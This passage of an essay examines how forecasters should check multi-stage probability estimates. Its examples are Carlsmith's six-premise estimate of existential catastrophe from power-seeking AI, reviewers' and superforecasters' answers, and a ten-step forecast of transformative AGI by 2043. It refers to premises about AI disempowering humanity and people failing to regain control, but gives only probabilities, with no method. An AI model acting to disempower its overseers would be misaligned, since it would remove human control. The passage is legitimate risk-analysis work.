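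The answer also depends on how he divides the methods. If he had split those that don't need aligned AI into two kinds and treated all three kinds as equally likely, the risk would have been 8.3%. His assumptions don't quite fit together either. He says that if AI is aligned, the AI-based methods are certain to work. With a 50% chance of alignment, those methods would account for the whole 50% chance of oversight, which leaves no chance for the other methods and makes the total risk 12.5%.

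His point about failed bans is more useful because a forecaster could easily overlook it. Suppose an AI accident leads governments to restrict research, and funding disappears, but someone eventually builds extremely powerful AI anyway, largely by having AI improve itself. People would then understand it less well than if research had continued. Grossi compares this with nuclear power, where the reaction to accidents may have slowed the development of safer reactors. "The cultural plateau failed" could mean that nobody tried to stop the research or that governments tried for ten years and then lost control of it. The chance that oversight works could be quite different in the two cases, so a forecaster should estimate both and average them.

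The list may also leave out other ways to survive. Grossi shows how hard it is to allow for these with a single extra item. If "some other survival story" has a 50% chance of failing, the risk halves to 3.1%. If that item contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls to 0.4%. He concludes there is no sensible basis for any particular number.

Adding a missing survival story to the list can only lower the estimated risk, so the product of the four failure probabilities is an upper bound. Carlsmith's product is a lower bound. If a forecaster estimates both for the same kind of catastrophe and the same deadline, the upper bound should be at least as high as the lower bound. If someone gets 5% from the premises and 2% from the failed survival stories, at least one of their conditional credences must be wrong. Few other checks can prove that a forecaster has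 made a mistake, but passing this one is very little evidence that the estimates are right.

### Comparing with a direct estimate

The shortest check is to estimate the probability of the catastrophe directly, without splitting it into stages. This method has its own faults, including a tendency to overrate the probability of a fluent story. Forecasters should write down their direct estimate before looking at the premises, because afterwards they may be tempted to multiply the premises' probabilities and call the result a direct estimate.

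Kokotajlo's answers to the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall figure is 65%. Several things could explain the difference:

- His later credences may be too low because he did not fully suppose the earlier premises. With timelines at 77%, the other five premises would have to multiply to 84% to reach 65%, an average of about 97% each. His answers multiply to 57%.
- He may include catastrophes in which some premise is false. These would have to contribute 21 or 22 percentage points, about a third of his total. The review form asked only about cases in which all six premises are true, but the published table has the broader heading of the probability of doom by 2070.
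- He may give extra weight to other pessimists' views in his overall figure and not in his answers to the premises. His review argues for deferring to them at least a little.

Kokotajlo worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, so the first explanation probably accounts for part of the gap, but we can't tell from the gap alone how much. Lifland avoided this ambiguity by giving two figures. He put the risk from cases in which all six premises are true at 30%, the product of his answers, and the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%.

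### What the superforecasters' numbers show

The superforecasters gave both kinds of answer. In September 2022, 21 of them worked alone. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where others added forecasts. Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest answers in May 2023.

| | Working alone, 2022 | After discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 85% | 90% |
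| 3. Alignment difficulty | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Product of the medians** | **0.9%** | **0.2%** |
| **Median overall estimate** | **0.3%** | **1%** |

The overall estimate was a third of the product in 2022 and five times the product in 2023. Medians can produce a gap in either direction even if every forecaster multiplies correctly, so the 2023 gap is not necessarily an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, though it looks like one.

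Suppose three forecasters each estimate the probability of two premises. One answers 10% and 90%, another answers 90% and 10%, and the third answers 20% to both. The products of their answers are 9%, 9% and 4%, so the median product is 9%. But the median answer to each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. The results differ even though nobody made a mistake, because both medians came from the forecaster with the lowest product.

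The individual answers from 2022 are better evidence. Twenty of the 21 superforecasters gave a number for every premise, and 13 of them gave an overall estimate that is almost exactly the product of their answers. Most of those 13 probably multiplied their answers to get the overall estimate, in which case it can't serve as a check on the product.

The clearest exceptions are two forecasters whose answers multiply to 0.4% and 0.007%, but who gave overall estimates of 15% and 5%. Each overall estimate equals that forecaster's answer on premise 5, so perhaps they misread one of the questions or entered a number in the wrong place. A third forecaster's product was 16%, higher than their overall estimate of 12%, whereas the fallacy would make the product lower.

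The superforecasters' answers can also show whether people who rate one premise high tend to rate the others high. The averages for the six premises multiply to 0.9%, while the 20 individual products average 1.5%. That gap is similar to the one among Carlsmith's reviewers, but it depends on one forecaster, whose product is 16%. Without that forecaster, both figures are 0.7%, so the answers provide hardly any evidence of such a correlation.

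At the end of the survey, after forecasters had split the risk into six parts, Good Judgment added a question asking them to compare the product of their estimates with a direct estimate. It also mentioned in the question that people may avoid extreme probabilities even when they are warranted. Asking for the direct estimate at the beginning would have made a better test.

The superforecasters also answered two broader questions that work as a two-stage version. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply 2.4%, compared with 1% for Carlsmith's scenario. Using fewer stages may have removed some bias, but the broader questions also allowed another 130 years and did not require the catastrophe to follow Carlsmith's premises. Separating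 these effects would require asking both versions with the same deadline and definition of catastrophe.

Carlsmith disagrees with the superforecasters most about the later premises. He thinks premise 6, whether permanent loss of power to AI would be an existential catastrophe, is largely a question of ethics, so he is less willing to defer to them on it. Replacing their 40% for premise 6 with his 95% would raise the product of their 2023 medians to only 0.5%. The product is low mainly because they gave premise 5 a probability of 5%.

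### A forecast with ten stages

The same dispute comes up outside estimates of catastrophe. In the 2023 essay "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied ten probabilities, each presented as conditional on the earlier steps, and got 0.4%. By transformative AGI they mean, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

The last column of the table shows the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 that their own numbers imply if the step in that row and every step above it come true.

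| Step | Their credence | Implied chance after this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 0.7% |
| 2. AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 1.7% |
| 3. Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% | 10% |
| 4. Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 17% |
| 5. Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 38% |
| 6. Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 54% |
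| 7. AI-caused delays do not derail it | 90% | 60% |
| 8. Wars do not derail it | 70% | 86% |
| 9. Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 95% |
| 10. Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 100% |

A forecaster who gave each of the ten stages a 50% probability would get a total of 0.1%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate is four times as high, equivalent to about 58% for every stage. The number of stages therefore has a large effect on the total, but that doesn't make the estimate wrong. If all ten stages are necessary, a forecaster who doesn't consider each one may have overlooked some of the obstacles.

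The last column makes it easier to judge their claim to have conditioned. If software can do human work, learns faster than people and costs less than $25 an hour, their numbers imply a 10% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. The right credence for steps 4 and 5 is an average over early and late arrival of such software. The first three steps might not all come true until 2042, which would leave no time to build the factories. A reader who pictures only early arrival will find the 60% and 46% for steps 4 and 5 too pessimistic, and may find the 10% far too low, because companies would have an enormous incentive to build chips, power stations and robots, and could use the software to help design them.

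The estimate may count some risks twice in its last five steps. If the chips, power stations and robots are all in place by 2043, no war, pandemic or depression has prevented their construction, so the chance that such a disaster derails the technology should be much lower than it was at the start. The estimate avoids this problem only if the earlier credences exclude such disasters. But the last five steps aren't the main reason the total is low. Without them it would be 1.1%, which is higher than the essay's headline figure but still a similar forecast.

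A critic who thinks the answer should be 10% therefore has to challenge the first five steps, particularly the 16% for cost. Raising that to 100% would bring the total to only 2.5%, so at least one other credence would have to rise too. Challenging specific credences is more useful than naming a fallacy, because the forecasters then know which claims to defend.

Progress in AI since 2023 can't settle the forecast, which runs to 2043. Better models are evidence mainly about the first three steps, and weaker evidence about robots and factories, except where they change how much people are willing to invest. Someone who now regards steps 1 and 2 as certain, but keeps the other eight credences, should raise their overall estimate from 0.4% to 1.7%. If that still seems much too low to them, they disagree with the later credences, and they could have raised that objection in 2023.

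### What to do when the estimates disagree

The forecaster should first check that the estimates are about the same event. Differences in the deadline, the kind of catastrophe or the meaning of a premise can easily make one estimate several times as large as another. One critic mocked Carlsmith for giving only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI, but later accepted the correction that Premise 2 is about *strong* incentives to build APS systems, a narrower category. Raising that premise's probability to 95% would only increase the product from 5.1% to 6.1%.

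If both estimates are of the same event, the forecaster can work out what would have to change for them to agree. Suppose someone shares Carlsmith's credences, whose product is 5%, but directly estimated the risk at 15%. They could remove the gap in three simple ways.

| Change | What the forecaster would have to believe |
|---|---|
| Raise the later credences | Premises 3, 4 and 5 are 60%, 80% and 65% likely, not 40%, 65% and 40% |
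| Add other routes | At least one premise is false in two thirds of catastrophes |
| Lower the direct estimate | The story seemed more likely as a whole than its parts justify |

The forecaster then looks for reasons for each change that would convince them even if they didn't know the resulting total. To raise premise 5 to 65%, they should be able to describe what usually happens after a trillion-dollar failure and why people don't recover control. To add other routes, they should name them and give each a probability. If they can do neither, they should lower the direct estimate, even if 15% still feels right.

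Several changes may each explain part of the gap between the product and other estimates. Forecasters should make these changes one at a time and recalculate after each, because raising the later credences and then adding a separate allowance for correlation would correct the same mistake twice.

Sometimes the two estimates will still differ. Averaging 5% and 15% to get 10% is reasonable if the forecaster can't tell which estimate is less reliable, but it shouldn't make them more confident, because they produced both from the same beliefs. They should publish both original estimates alongside the final one and explain what they changed. A reader who sees only "10%" can't tell whether the forecaster revised premise 5, added new routes to catastrophe or averaged the two estimates.
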